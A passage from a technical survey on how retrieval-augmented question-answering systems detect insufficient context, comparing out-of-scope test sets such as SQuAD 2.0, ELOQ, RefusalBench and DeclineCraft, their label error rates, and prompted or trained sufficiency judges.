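| Mistral 7B, HotpotQA | 7.6 → 9.2 | 60.4 → 44.2 | 32.0 → 46.6 |

Abstention fell in three of the four cases, but wrong answers increased in only one. Retrieval mostly replaced abstentions and wrong answers with correct ones. The final version of the paper omits the Llama results.

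More alarmingly, Rashtchian and Juan report that Google's Gemma model gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions with no context and 66.1% with insufficient context. They do not name the dataset or the prompt. The first percentage seems to cover every question in the dataset, while the second covers only those for which the retrieved text was insufficient, and those may be harder. The increase is large enough to suggest a real problem, but insufficient context may not have caused all of it.

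The best evidence from this study on insufficient context is the set in which people, rather than a model, judged each context. The five models tested abstained on 50–73% of the set's 52 questions with insufficient context and gave wrong answers to 15–40%.

### Correct answers from insufficient context

Models can also be right when the context is insufficient. Joren and colleagues found that leading models correctly answered 35–62% of such questions on the three larger datasets, where an automatic judge determined whether the context was sufficient.

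Some of these questions are easy to guess. The model has even odds on a yes-or-no question, or on whether Chvrches or Goodbye Mr. Mackenzie has more members. Others are ambiguous, such as one that asks for the spouse of a cast member from *King of the Mountain* without saying which one, and the model happens to choose the intended meaning.

In other cases the context supplies part of the answer and the model knows the rest. For example, a list of the actresses in *Claudine's Return* can help a model that remembers their television roles. The model may also complete a long chain of reasoning. To answer one question, it must compare several lists of winners to count the cyclists who have won all three women's equivalents of the Grand Tours in the same year.

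Joren and colleagues think knowledge from training explains most of the correct answers. It does not explain all of them, because many correct answers remained after they removed the questions the model could answer without context.

Labeling errors explain some of the rest. On the hand-labeled set, the automatic judge wrongly rated about 6.5% of the sufficient contexts as insufficient. On FreshQA, it rated 22.6% of all contexts as insufficient. If its error rate was the same there, about 5 of every 100 contexts were wrongly rated insufficient, which is more than a fifth of those with that rating.

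These results are a problem for any system that refuses whenever the context is insufficient. On Musique, the judge rated the context insufficient for 55.4% of questions, and GPT-4o answered 61.4% of those correctly. For every 100 questions, such a system would discard 34 correct answers and prevent at most 21 wrong ones.

The same rule looks much better on the hand-labeled set. Of the 52 questions with insufficient context, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 5 correctly and 21 incorrectly. Refusing all 52 would have prevented about four wrong answers for each correct one lost.

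The value of refusing depends on how much the model already knows about the subject. Refusing is probably more valuable for questions about a company's internal records, which the model did not see in training, than for trivia. Its value also depends on whether users need a source. Joren and colleagues' results do not reflect that need, because they counted an answer as correct if it matched the reference, even if the context did not support it.

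### An answer that looks sourced

A wrong answer does more damage when the user has no reason to doubt it. *Evaluation and Continual Improvement for an Enterprise AI Assistant* (Maharaj, Qian et al., 2024) describes how Adobe ranked the errors of an assistant for its business customers. The most severe errors were answers that looked right but were wrong. Answers that looked wrong and left the user stuck ranked second, and answers that looked wrong but could be fixed by the user, for instance by rephrasing the question, ranked third.

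Maharaj and colleagues developed this ranking after an early version of the assistant made errors more than half the time and users did not seem to notice how high the rate was. The researchers take this to mean that users tolerate some errors better than others. It could also mean that users believed many of the wrong answers.

Peng, Evfimievski and colleagues cite this study as evidence that out-of-scope questions are the leading cause of convincing wrong answers from enterprise assistants. The study supports this only weakly. Its breakdown of errors covers one component of one assistant over one development period, and the caption describes the numbers as "illustrative data, real labels", so they are not measured error rates.

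In that example, out-of-scope questions account for 21.6% of all errors and are the largest source of answers that look right but are wrong. Hallucination accounts for 17.0% and poor document retrieval for 13.6%. If less severe errors are included, hallucination is by far the largest category. Maharaj and colleagues do not define "out-of-scope", so the label may include questions that had nothing to do with the product. *Evaluation and Incident Prevention in an Enterprise AI Assistant* (2025), a follow-up, reports that Adobe made the assistant generally available only in June 2024 and describes the earlier approach as preliminary.

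After Adobe added a detector, the share of convincing errors from out-of-scope questions fell from 21.6% to 6.2%, but questions that the detector wrongly rejected appeared as a new category, at 6.9%. Adobe then let users override a rejection, which made false refusals less harmful because users could still get an answer.

The study of legal tools provides better evidence from deployed products. Magesh and colleagues wrote or selected 202 legal questions, registered them publicly before testing, and graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters product, each hallucinated on about 17% of the questions, and Westlaw's tool on about 33%. All three hallucinated less than GPT-4 without retrieval.

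Only some of those errors began with missing text. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinations from Lexis+ AI, 34% of those from Ask Practical Law AI and 20% of those from Westlaw's tool. Multiplying these shares by the tools' hallucination rates suggests that failed retrieval contributed to wrong or badly sourced answers on roughly 6–8% of all questions. Many others came from misreading a relevant document, errors that a detector of missing answers would not catch.

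The tools did not always answer when they lacked the right material. Ask Practical Law AI searched a much smaller collection than the other two and refused or gave an answer without citations for 62% of questions, compared with 18% for Lexis+ AI and 25% for Westlaw's tool. The tools also did well on the 22 questions with a false premise, so the Wilgarten answer is not typical.

Magesh and colleagues published their study in a journal in June 2025 but ran the tests between March and May 2024. LexisNexis has since released a new version of its tool, so LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) warns lawyers to read the results with caution. The error rates may be out of date, but this kind of error is just as hard to spot in any version.

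A lawyer can discover that a case is invented by looking it up, but to discover that a real case does not support the answer, the lawyer has to read it, check whether it still applies and compare it with what the tool claimed. LexisNexis advertised its linked citations as "100% hallucination-free", which is true of the citation to *Luther v. Locke* in the narrow sense that the case exists. A reader would have to open the opinion to learn that Judge Wilgarten did not write it.

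## How out-of-scope questions are produced

To test a detector, researchers need questions that the accompanying text is certain not to answer. They call these questions negatives, and good ones are hard to make.

In *Know What You Don't Know*, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) set two requirements for out-of-scope questions. The question has to be relevant to the passage, since otherwise a program could identify it as out of scope by counting shared words. The passage also has to contain a plausible wrong answer of the type the question asks for. If a question asks which company began in 1992 and the passage mentions no company, a program can reject the question without understanding it or the passage.

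The answer must also be missing from the passage, and the question's wording must not reveal that. For example, if the word "never" appeared mainly in unanswerable questions, a detector could score well without using the passage.

The passage paired with an out-of-scope question should lack the answer but still seem relevant, and these requirements conflict. A random passage almost certainly lacks the answer, but it is obviously irrelevant. A closely related passage is a better test, but it may give the answer in different words.

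### People write the questions

Rajpurkar and colleagues paid crowdworkers to write 53,775 unanswerable questions about Wikipedia paragraphs for the SQuAD 2.0 dataset. Each worker received a whole article and wrote up to five questions per paragraph. Workers were told to write questions that mentioned something in the paragraph, could not be answered from that paragraph alone, and had a plausible but incorrect answer in it. They also saw answerable questions from the first version of SQuAD, which encouraged them to write in a similar style.

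One paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty that prohibited hunting right and gray whales, and then the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. A worker asked for the name of the 1937 treaty, which the paragraph does not give, but a careless reader might answer "Bald Eagle Protection Act". When people or the models of 2018 wrongly answered an unanswerable question, they gave the wrong answer the worker had intended about half the time.

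Workers earned $10.50 an hour and were supposed to spend seven minutes on each paragraph. At that pace, a question cost at least 25 cents in wages.

When Rajpurkar and colleagues inspected 100 of the questions, 7 turned out to be answerable. Another 69 changed or contradicted a detail from the paragraph, for instance by swapping a date or replacing a word with its opposite. In one paragraph, the extinction of the dinosaurs allowed rainforests to spread, and the question asks whose extinction led to the rainforests' decline. The remaining 24 asked for something the paragraph does not cover, such as who discovered the plague bacterium. People use RAG systems to get information, so most of their unanswerable questions are probably more like the one about the bacterium.

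The same study tried two cheaper methods. One paired an existing question with a similar paragraph from the same article, and the other changed names, numbers and adjectives in a question by fixed rules. The best model's F1 score was 15 points higher with the first method than on SQuAD 2.0, and 22 points higher with the second. The paid writers' unanswerable questions were therefore harder, at least for the models of 2018.

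Language models later outscored people on the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0, according to *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension* (2023). But models trained on that dataset did poorly on other kinds of text, and unanswerable questions that arose naturally remained difficult. The models may have learned the habits of the paid question writers, such as their frequent use of antonyms. The results fit that explanation but do not prove it, because the test sets also differ in other ways.

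For *REPLIQA*, Monteiro, Noël and colleagues (2024) collected unanswerable questions without asking anyone to write them on purpose. They hired a company whose workers in India invented 17,954 documents of about 1,000 words each, including local news stories about made-up people and places. A program summarized each document, and a second group of workers wrote five questions from the summary without seeing the document. A third group then looked for the answers in the full text and tagged a question as unanswerable if the answer was not there. They tagged about a fifth of the questions, roughly 18,600, as unanswerable.

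The question writers could not know which questions the document did not answer, so they had no reason to phrase those differently. Workers in the third group earned the same for a tag as for an answer, so they had no incentive to make up an answer, though the equal pay may have encouraged some to stop looking too soon.

For 620 rupees in wages, or a little over $7, Monteiro and colleagues got a new document, four answerable questions and, on average, one unanswerable question.

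The events in RepLiQA are fictional, so a model cannot have learned the answers in training unless its training data included the test set. The researchers released the test set in five parts between June 2024 and June 2025 to delay its use in training. All five parts have been public for more than a year, so a recent model may have trained on them.

### Swapping the passage

Keeping an existing question and changing the passage takes less work than writing a new question. Lajewska and Balog (2024) did this for conversational question-answering systems in *Towards Reliable and Factual Response Generation*. For each question in their test set, CAsT-answerability, they took the five most relevant passages, in which annotators had already marked any parts of an answer, and added five randomly chosen non-relevant passages.

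To imitate search results, Lajewska and Balog formed every possible set of three passages for each of 38 test questions. A set counted as unanswerable if none of its passages contained any part of an answer. This produced 4,539 sets, of which 504 were unanswerable. The sets overlap heavily, so these 504 provide much less evidence than 504 separate questions would. The random passages also make the task easier than it would be in practice, because a failed search usually returns near matches.

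Sulem, Hay and Roth (2022), in *Yes, No or IDK*, looked for closer matches between questions and passages that don't answer them. They used yes-or-no questions, which are easy to answer too hastily. For example, "She married a lawyer from New York" does not settle whether she married in New York. They took half the questions in an existing dataset, BoolQ, and paired each question with the passage from elsewhere in the dataset that shared the most nouns and verbs with it. The resulting dataset, BoolQ3L, has about 6,300 unanswerable pairs.

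Two of the researchers checked 200 pairs and found that 93–95% were correctly labeled. However, they judged 33–63% of the passages to be unrelated to the question, depending on the sample and who was judging, so shared words are a poor guide to shared subject matter. The questions come from the same source as the answerable ones, and the passages also appear in answerable pairs, so a detector can't rely on give-away wording and has to compare the question with the passage.

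Retrieving passages with a real search engine produces more convincing negatives. *Knowing When You Don't Know* (2023) describes NoMIRACL, a dataset covering 18 languages. Native speakers each read a 100-word extract from Wikipedia and wrote a question. A search of Wikipedia in the same language returned up to ten passages for each question, and annotators judged whether each passage answered it. The unanswerable subset contains the 24,825 questions that none of the passages answered. Another 31,232 questions have at least one relevant passage.

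One writer asked what the AC button on a calculator stands for. The search returned a page about AC voltage controllers and a page about calculators that describes other buttons. Deployed systems receive this kind of near match, which arose here without anyone trying to mislead the model.

Some of the questions are in the unanswerable subset only because of spelling mistakes. Many others have answers that a language model could have learned elsewhere. For example, "All clear" is a correct reply to the calculator question even though none of the ten passages supports it. Such a test therefore has to score whether the model recognized that the passages were insufficient. Thakur, Bonifacio and colleagues do this by asking the model only whether the answer is present in the passages.

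### Turning a model's guesses into questions

ELOQ, the test set with the question about Justin Jefferson, keeps the document and generates new questions about it. Peng, Evfimievski and colleagues call the method "guided hallucination" because it uses a language model's tendency to invent plausible details.

Suppose the document is this short news item, made up for illustration:

> Eastmere opened a ferry to Gull Island on Monday. The boat carries 120 passengers and takes 40 minutes. A ticket costs $8. The ferry replaces a bridge that closed in March. Mayor Dana Ruiz joined the first crossing.

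The method then works as follows:

1. **Extract the claims.** A language model lists the main facts as separate sentences. Here there are six: the opening, the capacity, the crossing time, the price, the bridge and the mayor's trip.
2. **Mask a third of them.** The program sorts the claims into three groups and replaces one group, say the crossing time and the mayor's trip, with the word "(missing)".
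3. **Guess the missing claims.** The model receives the list with its gaps, but not the article, and fills them in. It might write that the ferry runs on batteries and that local officials expect more tourists.
4. **Repeat.** The guesses stay in the list while the program masks the next group. After all three groups have had a turn, none of the original claims is left. The program runs several such rounds, for example three.
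5. **Drop supported claims.** The final list might include "Eastmere has a ferry service to Gull Island" and "Gull Island residents travel free". The article supports the first of these, so the model removes it.
6. **Write the questions.** The model turns each remaining claim into a question of 13 to 18 words, such as "How do Gull Island residents prove that they qualify for free travel on the new ferry?"
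7. **Filter.** The model checks the questions against the article and discards any that it judges answerable.

Repeating the process moves the claims away from the article but keeps them on the same subject. Two-thirds of the list is still true when the model makes its first guesses, but from the second round on, the model has only its own earlier guesses to work from.

The article doesn't answer the question about free travel, and it doesn't support the premise that residents travel free. The Jefferson question likewise presupposes that he lacked speed. Many ELOQ questions probably have unsupported premises because they all begin as invented claims. A detector might therefore do well on ELOQ by identifying such premises, but still miss an out-of-scope question without one, such as how many crew members the ferry has.

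Peng, Evfimievski and colleagues applied the method to 2,000 news articles published between January and September 2024, 200 on each of ten topics, and shortened each to about 300 words. The main part of the resulting dataset has 10,105 out-of-scope questions and 8,949 answerable ones, all labeled automatically. A smaller part has 113 out-of-scope and 103 answerable questions that people checked. Generating everything with GPT-4o mini cost about $80, or less than a cent per out-of-scope question.

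Two graduate students labeled each question in the smaller part, and two others settled disagreements. The automatic labels were correct for 94.91% of the 216 questions, with 11 errors. About half of the errors were answerable questions labeled out-of-scope, and the rest were out-of-scope questions labeled answerable.

An error rate of about 5% is similar to that of human-written sets. Another automatic method, *AGent* (2023), may do better. A hand check found 1 answerable question among 100 candidates based on SQuAD and 2 among 100 based on HotpotQA, compared with 7 among 100 in SQuAD 2.0. These samples are small, so they suggest only that automatic labels need not be worse than those of paid writers.

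#### Do the questions resemble their articles?

ELOQ tests whether its questions seem relevant by using each one to search all 2,000 articles. Across five search methods, the source article ranked first for 46–56% of the questions and in the top ten for 75–85%. So most questions are close enough to their source to retrieve it, even though it does not contain the answer.

Using ELOQ to test a whole RAG system could produce scoring errors on the other questions. The labels cover only the source article, so if the search returns a different article that contains the answer, the test would count a correct answer as a mistake.

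Using recent articles does not guarantee that a model lacks the answer either. The Jefferson article appeared in 2024, after the training data for most of the tested models ended, but the question is about a draft in 2020. Reporters covered that draft at the time, so a model could have learned about it.

#### Two problems in the published prompts

The final filter is supposed to remove answerable questions, but the published prompt only tells the model to check whether the question mentions people, places, organizations or other entities that are absent from the document. The question about free ferry travel mentions only Gull Island and the ferry, which are both in the article. A model that followed the prompt literally could therefore discard this question, even though the answer is missing. A question that mentions the ferry's Norwegian builder would pass because the builder is not in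 the article.

This pushes the set toward questions that contain an unfamiliar name or event, such as the 2020 draft. The prompt for answerable questions, by contrast, includes an instruction to avoid entities that the document does not mention. A simple program that checks whether every name in the question appears in the article might therefore perform well on ELOQ without looking for an answer.

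One prompt also asks for "intentionally confusing" questions, while the other asks for clear ones. Both kinds average 16 words, so length does not distinguish them, but ELOQ does not report testing whether other features of the wording do.

The second problem is in the masking step. In the algorithm, the model fills the gaps without access to the article, so that it can't copy the missing facts. But the published prompt includes an instruction to read "the document below" and a slot for a document. The slot may just be mislabeled and meant for the list of claims, which has no other place in the prompt. Anyone who reuses the prompt should keep the article out of that slot.

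### Damaging an answerable case

*RefusalBench* starts with a question and context that models handle correctly, then introduces a defect. For example, removing a chief executive's name from a passage creates a missing-information case when the question asks who the chief executive is. Muhamed and colleagues wrote 176 instructions for such changes, about ten for each combination of defect and intensity.

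They applied the instructions to 100 questions from Natural Questions, each with one passage, and 100 from GaRAGe, each with several passages. Several language models each produced a version of every change. All the models then checked every version against seven criteria, including whether it followed the instruction and whether the defect was severe enough. They kept only the versions that every model approved, which left 1,600 cases from Natural Questions and 1,506 from GaRAGe.

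Unanimity matters because models tend to approve their own changes more often than those written by other models (91.0% versus 82.1% on the Natural Questions cases). Claude Sonnet 4 was an exception, approving only 75.7% of its own changes while the other models approved 97.3% of them. For some pairs of models, agreement was barely better than chance.

Even a unanimous vote did not remove every bad case. An expert reviewed 180 cases from each set and accepted 93.1% of those based on Natural Questions and 88.3% of those based on GaRAGe. The models must therefore make some of the same mistakes. These rates cover all six kinds of defect, so the error rate for missing information alone could be higher. Missing information and ambiguity were the hardest defects for every model to produce. Even after a fact is deleted, the rest of the passage may still imply it.

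Another risk is that a model may answer a starting question from its training even after the answer has been removed from the passage. Muhamed and colleagues chose Natural Questions cases that all the leading models they tested had answered correctly, so that any later failure would be due to the defect. But these questions are well known and their answers are in Wikipedia, so a model may have learned them in training.

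The researchers argue that new cases should be generated for each round of testing, because models may learn the old ones. They support this with a bound on the error of a fixed test. Let $n$ be the number of questions, $\epsilon$ the largest error that a researcher will tolerate, and $\Delta$ the largest gap that has opened up between a model's true average score on the original kind of question and on current ones. As long as $\Delta$ is smaller than $\epsilon$, the probability of an error larger than $\epsilon$ is at most

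$$2e^{-2n(\epsilon-\Delta)^2}.$$

With 1,600 questions and a tolerance of 5 percentage points, the bound is below 0.1% if there is no drift. A drift of 3 points raises it to about 56%, and at 5 points the bound guarantees nothing. Adding questions cannot compensate for drift that exceeds the tolerance. New cases help only if their source material is also new. Another batch based on the same 100 Natural Questions would still have answers that models may know.

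### Using facts newer than the collection

Documents are unlikely to contain facts that arose after they were written. In UAEval4RAG, Peng, Choubey and colleagues use this idea to produce out-of-database requests. They first extract key phrases, such as "Disney", from a collection. A program then searches for recent news articles on those subjects, and a language model writes a question and answer from each one. Finally, the collection's own search retrieves passages for each question, and a model checks that none of them contains the answer.

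The method works for any collection, and its questions have known answers. They also resemble questions that users commonly ask in practice about events after the collection's last update. Three of the researchers judged 100 requests for each of two collections and found that 92% fitted their intended category. That rate covers all six categories, not just out-of-database requests.

The check can miss answers that require combining passages, because the model examines each passage separately. For example, the two passages that together give the birth year of the director of *Parasite* would both pass. News questions can also be too easy to recognize as out of scope, because a recent date or event may show that the question is newer than the collection. Peng, Choubey and colleagues classify out-of-database requests as easy for the models they tested.

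DeclineCraft, the Minecraft test, has more safeguards. The search can use only the March 2025 wiki, and Thakur and colleagues drew the unanswerable questions from 170 pages created later, excluding older pages that had been updated since.

The question about copper horse armor shows how the method works. A language model read three random passages from the old wiki and wrote a short scenario in which a player rides a horse toward a fence. The program searched for the five new passages most similar to the scenario and picked one at random. The model listed facts from that passage that were not in the three most similar old passages. The program chose the fact that copper armor gives 4 points, and the model wrote a question with that answer.

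Answerable questions go through the same steps, except that the chosen passage comes from the old wiki. The same model therefore writes both kinds of question with the same instructions, which avoids the difference in tone between the two ELOQ prompts.

The scenario makes the test harder by leading the search to the passages it was based on. The search returned at least one of these passages for 71.3% of the unanswerable questions. When the researchers removed the scenarios, the average abstention rate of ten models rose from 50.9% to 57.4%.

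#### Checking whether the fact is new

A page's date is not enough to label a question unanswerable, because a new page can repeat an old fact. To catch this, a second model searches the old wiki for both the fact and the answer, and rejects the question if it finds either. In a trial with three question-writing models, this check rejected 17–20% of the drafts meant to be unanswerable, because the supposedly new fact was already in the old wiki.

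Thakur and colleagues also reviewed every unanswerable question by hand. They found none that the old wiki answered. They replaced 21 that made no sense in the game, such as one about a creeper (a monster that explodes) with a diamond sword, but kept questions that a player could guess by analogy, such as whether copper tools accept the same enchantments as iron ones.

Without retrieval, no model with an unknown training date scored higher than GPT-OSS 120B, whose correct answers were lucky guesses. The researchers therefore found no sign that any of these models had learned the new pages. Future models may well learn them, and the test would then need a later cutoff date.

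#### Checking the wording

A word such as "new" reveals that a question is out of scope, so the program rejects questions containing "new", "recently", "update", the names of months and similar words. The question-writing model does not receive this list. In a pilot, including the list in the instructions made the wording stiffer, which made it easier for a program to tell out-of-scope questions from in-scope ones.

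To measure the remaining clues, Thakur and colleagues trained a simple classifier on only the words of the questions. They measured its AUC, the probability that it scores a random unanswerable question higher than a random answerable one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. The classifier's AUC was 0.80 on the full questions but only 0.57 after they removed every word that appears in a wiki page title.

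Most of the difference therefore comes from item names such as "copper horse armor", which are unavoidable in a test about new items. But if a researcher trains a detector on some of the questions and tests it on the rest, the results could be misleading, because the detector might only learn which items are new. Style also depends on which model writes the questions. In the trial of three models, the AUC for style alone ranged from 0.52 to 0.65.

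### Comparing the test sets

The table compares the nine sets. Its ratings for realism and for the risk that a model already knows the answer are rough judgments based on how each set was made.

| Test set | Realism | Errors found in labels | Cost | Risk that the model knows the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | Low: people wrote questions to mislead | 7 of 100 | At least 25 cents per question | High |
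| RepLiQA | Medium: ordinary questions about fictional events | No comparable rate; workers checked the full document | About $7 per document | Low at first, higher since release |
| CAsT-answerability | Low: random passages | No comparable rate; based on human annotations | Low | High |
| BoolQ3L | Low to medium: real questions, often unrelated passages | 5–7% | Very low | High |
| NoMIRACL | High: real search results | No comparable rate; people judged every passage | High: native speakers of 18 languages | High |
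| ELOQ | Medium: related questions, often with invented premises | 5%, including answerable questions | About $80 in total | Medium |
| UAEval4RAG (out-of-database) | Medium to high: events after the last update | 8%, across all six categories | Low | Low while the news is fresh |
| RefusalBench | Low to medium: deliberate defects | 7% and 12%, across all six categories | Medium: several models check each case | High for Natural Questions |
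| DeclineCraft | Medium to high: an outdated wiki | None answerable in the hand review | Medium: model checks and a hand review | Low for older models, apart from guesses |

The error rates are not directly comparable because SQuAD 2.0 counts only questions that the paragraph answers as errors, while RefusalBench also counts cases where the defect is too mild or of the wrong kind.

No set is best for every purpose. NoMIRACL has the most natural search failures, but a model may already know many of the answers. DeclineCraft controls better for what the model already knows, but it covers only one game, and a language model generated its scenarios. ELOQ makes it easy to produce thousands of training examples, but a detector trained on them should also be tested on questions from another source, in case it has learned patterns specific to ELOQ.

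### Why "nowhere in the collection" is harder to check

A person can verify that one passage does not contain an answer by reading it, but verifying this for a whole collection would require reading every passage and checking whether any of them answer the question in combination. The old Minecraft wiki has 11,612 passages, which make more than 67 million pairs.

Researchers therefore search the collection and check the top results. This search can miss an answer that is in the collection, which is also a weakness of the systems they want to test. A checker that relied on the same search would have labeled the question about typhoons in the Philippines unanswerable.

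A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the collection actually answers a share $a$ of the draft questions, and the check catches a share $c$ of those. If the check never rejects a question that is truly unanswerable, the share of wrong labels among the questions that remain is

$$\frac{a(1-c)}{1-ac}.$$

With $a=0.2$, close to the rate at which the Minecraft check rejected drafts, a check that catches 90% of the answerable drafts leaves 2.4% of labels wrong, and one that catches 60% leaves 9.1%. The value of $c$ depends on the search and the model that reads the results, and it is hard to measure because nobody knows how many answers the check missed.

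These errors also lower the scores of better systems the most. If a system's search is stronger than the one used to make the labels, it may find an answer that the checker missed. The test would then count its correct answer as a failure to abstain.

A label marking a question as out of scope is more trustworthy when there is a reason, independent of the search, to expect the answer to be missing. In DeclineCraft, that reason is the date a feature appeared. In RepLiQA, it is that the documents are fictional, so an invented person probably appears in only one of them. Neither reason applies to an ordinary question about a company archive, where the answer may be in a file no one checked.

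If a detector receives only a question and a few passages, it is enough to label whether those passages answer the question. The label must cover the whole collection if the test includes the search, or if the system tells users that the collection has no answer.

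## Asking a language model whether the context suffices

A language model can serve as the detector in two ways. The first is to add an instruction to the prompt that produces the answer:

> Answer the question from the passages below. If they do not contain the answer, reply only that the documents do not contain it.

The second is to make a separate call before anything answers the question:

> Below are a question and some passages. Do not answer the question. List the facts that an answer would need, and check whether the passages, taken together, contain each one. End with "sufficient" or "insufficient".

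A model that receives the second prompt is a prompted judge. The instruction adds almost no computation, because the model has to write a reply anyway. A judge requires an extra model call for every question, but it gives its verdict before the system writes an answer, so the developer can still decide what the system should do next. One judge can also serve several answering models.

### An instruction in the answering prompt

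Peng, Evfimievski and colleagues tested six models from 2023 and 2024 on the 10,105 automatically labeled out-of-scope questions in ELOQ. Every prompt included the news article the question was based on. The basic prompt's only instruction was to answer from the document. The second prompt added a sample document with two questions and suitable replies, and the third included an instruction to reason step by step. The table shows how often each model made clear that the document did not answer the question.

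| Model | Basic prompt | Two examples | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 13.9% | 62.4% | 61.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 62.1% | 77.9% | 79.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 66.0% | 77.4% | 76.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.1% | 81.2% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 69.9% | 82.6% | 87.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71.0% | 82.0% | 92.0% |

Peng, Evfimievski and colleagues think the two largest models did best with the third prompt because they reason better. But unlike the basic prompt, the third prompt also told the model to state when the document could not answer the question, so the 21-point gain for Llama 3.3 70B cannot be attributed to reasoning alone. A fourth prompt with that instruction but no request for reasoning would have separated the two effects. GPT-3.5 improved about as much with two examples as with the third prompt, so its main problem may have been that nothing in the basic prompt suggested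 it could decline.

GPT-4o mini graded each reply nine times, and the majority grade counted. Any reply that included an attempt at an answer failed, even if it later said that the document did not support one. On 113 replies that people also graded, GPT-4o mini's grades matched theirs 98.2% of the time.

A more serious limitation is that these figures cover only out-of-scope questions, so a model that declined every question would score 100%. *Dr. No* (2026), a study mainly of questions about images, reports that on one of its test sets, an instruction to abstain greatly improved results on unanswerable questions, but accuracy on answerable ones collapsed.

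Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, measured both kinds of error in three small open models. When the five passages were close matches that did not contain the answer, models told only to use the context answered about 6% of questions on average. An explicit instruction to abstain reduced this to 0.3%. When the passages did contain the answer, the instruction cut the share of questions answered from 91.7% to 79.3%. Across 3,000 runs, it suppressed 378 answers, of which 54% had been wrong and 46% correct.

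Llama 3.1 8B, which was included in both tests, declined to answer 77.5% of ELOQ's questions under the third prompt, but at least 99% of Setiawan's questions without an answer. ELOQ's questions may be harder because a model wrote them to fit the article closely. Setiawan's reply format may also have increased the rate of declining. The first field of each reply had to be "answer" or "abstain", so the models had an explicit option to abstain even when the prompt had no abstention instruction.

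### A separate judge

Joren and colleagues built an automatic judge by prompting a model to list the questions it would need to settle, answer them one at a time, explain its verdict, and end with a 1 if the context is sufficient or a 0 if it is insufficient.

In the prompt's one worked example, the question is what year the publisher of *Roald Dahl's Guide to Railway Safety* ceased to exist. According to the context, the British Railways Board published the booklet and operated from 1963 to 2001. The example's verdict is "sufficient" because these two facts together give the answer, even though no sentence links the booklet to 2001.

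Joren and colleagues tested the judge on their 115 hand-labeled examples, which came from four public question sets. They chose hard cases, in which an insufficient context often mentioned the person or thing in the question. They compared Gemini 1.5 Pro, a leading Google model of 2024, with three alternatives:

- FLAMe, a smaller Google model trained for grading tasks.
- An entailment model, which checks whether the context supports the reference answer.
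- Answer matching, which only checks whether the reference answer appears in the context.

The target class here is sufficient context. The last two columns are calculated from the published percentages, which are consistent with 62 sufficient and 53 insufficient contexts.

| Method | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Missed detections | Sufficient contexts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, one example | 93.0% | 93.5% | 93.5% | 4 | 4 |
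| FLAMe | 87.8% | 85.3% | 93.5% | 10 | 4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, no example | 87.0% | 88.5% | 87.1% | 7 | 8 |
| Entailment model | 82.6% | 93.8% | 72.6% | 3 | 17 |
| Answer matching | 80.9% | 87.0% | 75.8% | 7 | 15 |

The entailment model and answer matching need a reference answer, so neither can run in a live system. Of the methods that can, FLAMe missed 10 of the 53 insufficient contexts, while Gemini, when given an example, missed 4.

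The published FLAMe prompt swaps the definitions of "sufficient" and "insufficient". FLAMe's good score suggests that this is a mistake in the printed version. Anyone reusing the prompt would need to correct this first.

#### What 115 cases can show

The test is large enough to show that Gemini beats answer matching as a judge, since it got 14 more cases right and chance is unlikely to explain that gap. Its lead over FLAMe is only six cases, which could be luck. Gemini got 107 of 115 cases right, so the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 87% to 96%.

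That interval accounts only for chance variation in which similar cases were sampled. The cases came from public trivia and search questions, so they offer little guidance on contracts or medical records. Rashtchian and Juan also say they used several techniques to improve the prompt. If the team compared versions of the prompt on these same 115 cases, the best version's score is somewhat inflated.

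Accuracy varied widely between question sets in a later test. Jain and Garimella (2025), in *Knowing What's Missing*, used Joren and colleagues' judge with GPT-4o on eleven larger or more varied sets. Accuracy ranged from 87.8% on one set of Wikipedia questions down to 59.5% on a version of Musique in which about half the questions are unanswerable, so guessing would score about 50%. The change of model and errors in the labels may explain some of the drop from 93%, but a developer should not expect that accuracy on a new collection without testing it.

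The wording of the judge's task also matters. For ELOQ's separate judging call, Peng, Evfimievski and colleagues reused their filter prompt, which has the model check the question for unfamiliar names rather than the document for an answer. The filter had already removed the questions the judge was most likely to miss, so the test favors this judge.

### Why passages need to be judged together

FLAMe can process only a short text at a time, so Joren and colleagues cut each context into chunks of 1,600 tokens (words or parts of words) and ran FLAMe on each chunk separately. They counted the context as sufficient if FLAMe labeled any chunk sufficient.

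This rule can make the system reject sufficient contexts and approve insufficient ones. If the two passages that together give the birth year of *Parasite*'s director fall in different chunks, an accurate judge will reject both, and the system will decline a question it could have answered. The rule also gives the judge several chances to approve an insufficient context by mistake. If it wrongly approves 5% of chunks and its mistakes are independent, it will wrongly approve about 19% of contexts with four chunks, since $1-0.95^4\approx0.19$. FLAMe's errors in the table fit this pattern, with 10 missed detections and 4 wrong flags, although a weaker model could make the same errors for other reasons.

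*SURE-RAG* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026) studied other ways to combine verdicts on single passages. After the system drafts an answer, a small trained model compares the draft with each passage and estimates the probabilities that the passage supports the draft, refutes it or does neither.

A simple program might then take the highest score. Suppose the draft answer is "1969" and the context contains Bong Joon-ho's biography but nothing that names him as the director of *Parasite*. The biography alone could get a support score of 0.9, and the system would answer without evidence that Bong directed the film. Averaging the scores can instead give too little weight to one important passage. If one passage refutes the draft with a probability of 0.95 and four unrelated passages score 0, the average is only 0.19.

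SURE-RAG instead summarizes the whole set of scores. It records the strongest support, the strongest refutation, how much the passages disagree, whether any passage supports the claim, and how uncertain the search was. A second small classifier uses this summary to label the draft as supported, refuted or insufficiently supported, and the system answers only if the label is "supported".

Qiu and colleagues tested the method on 4,026 cases built from 900 HotpotQA questions. Some contexts had all the necessary facts, some lacked one, and some had only related or irrelevant text. In others, the researchers changed the answer so that the passages contradicted it. They measured performance by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three labels.

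| Method | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Highest score of any passage | 0.59 |
| Average score | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o as judge (438 cases) | 0.73 |
| SURE-RAG without its search score | 0.84 |
| Trained model given all passages at once | 0.89 |
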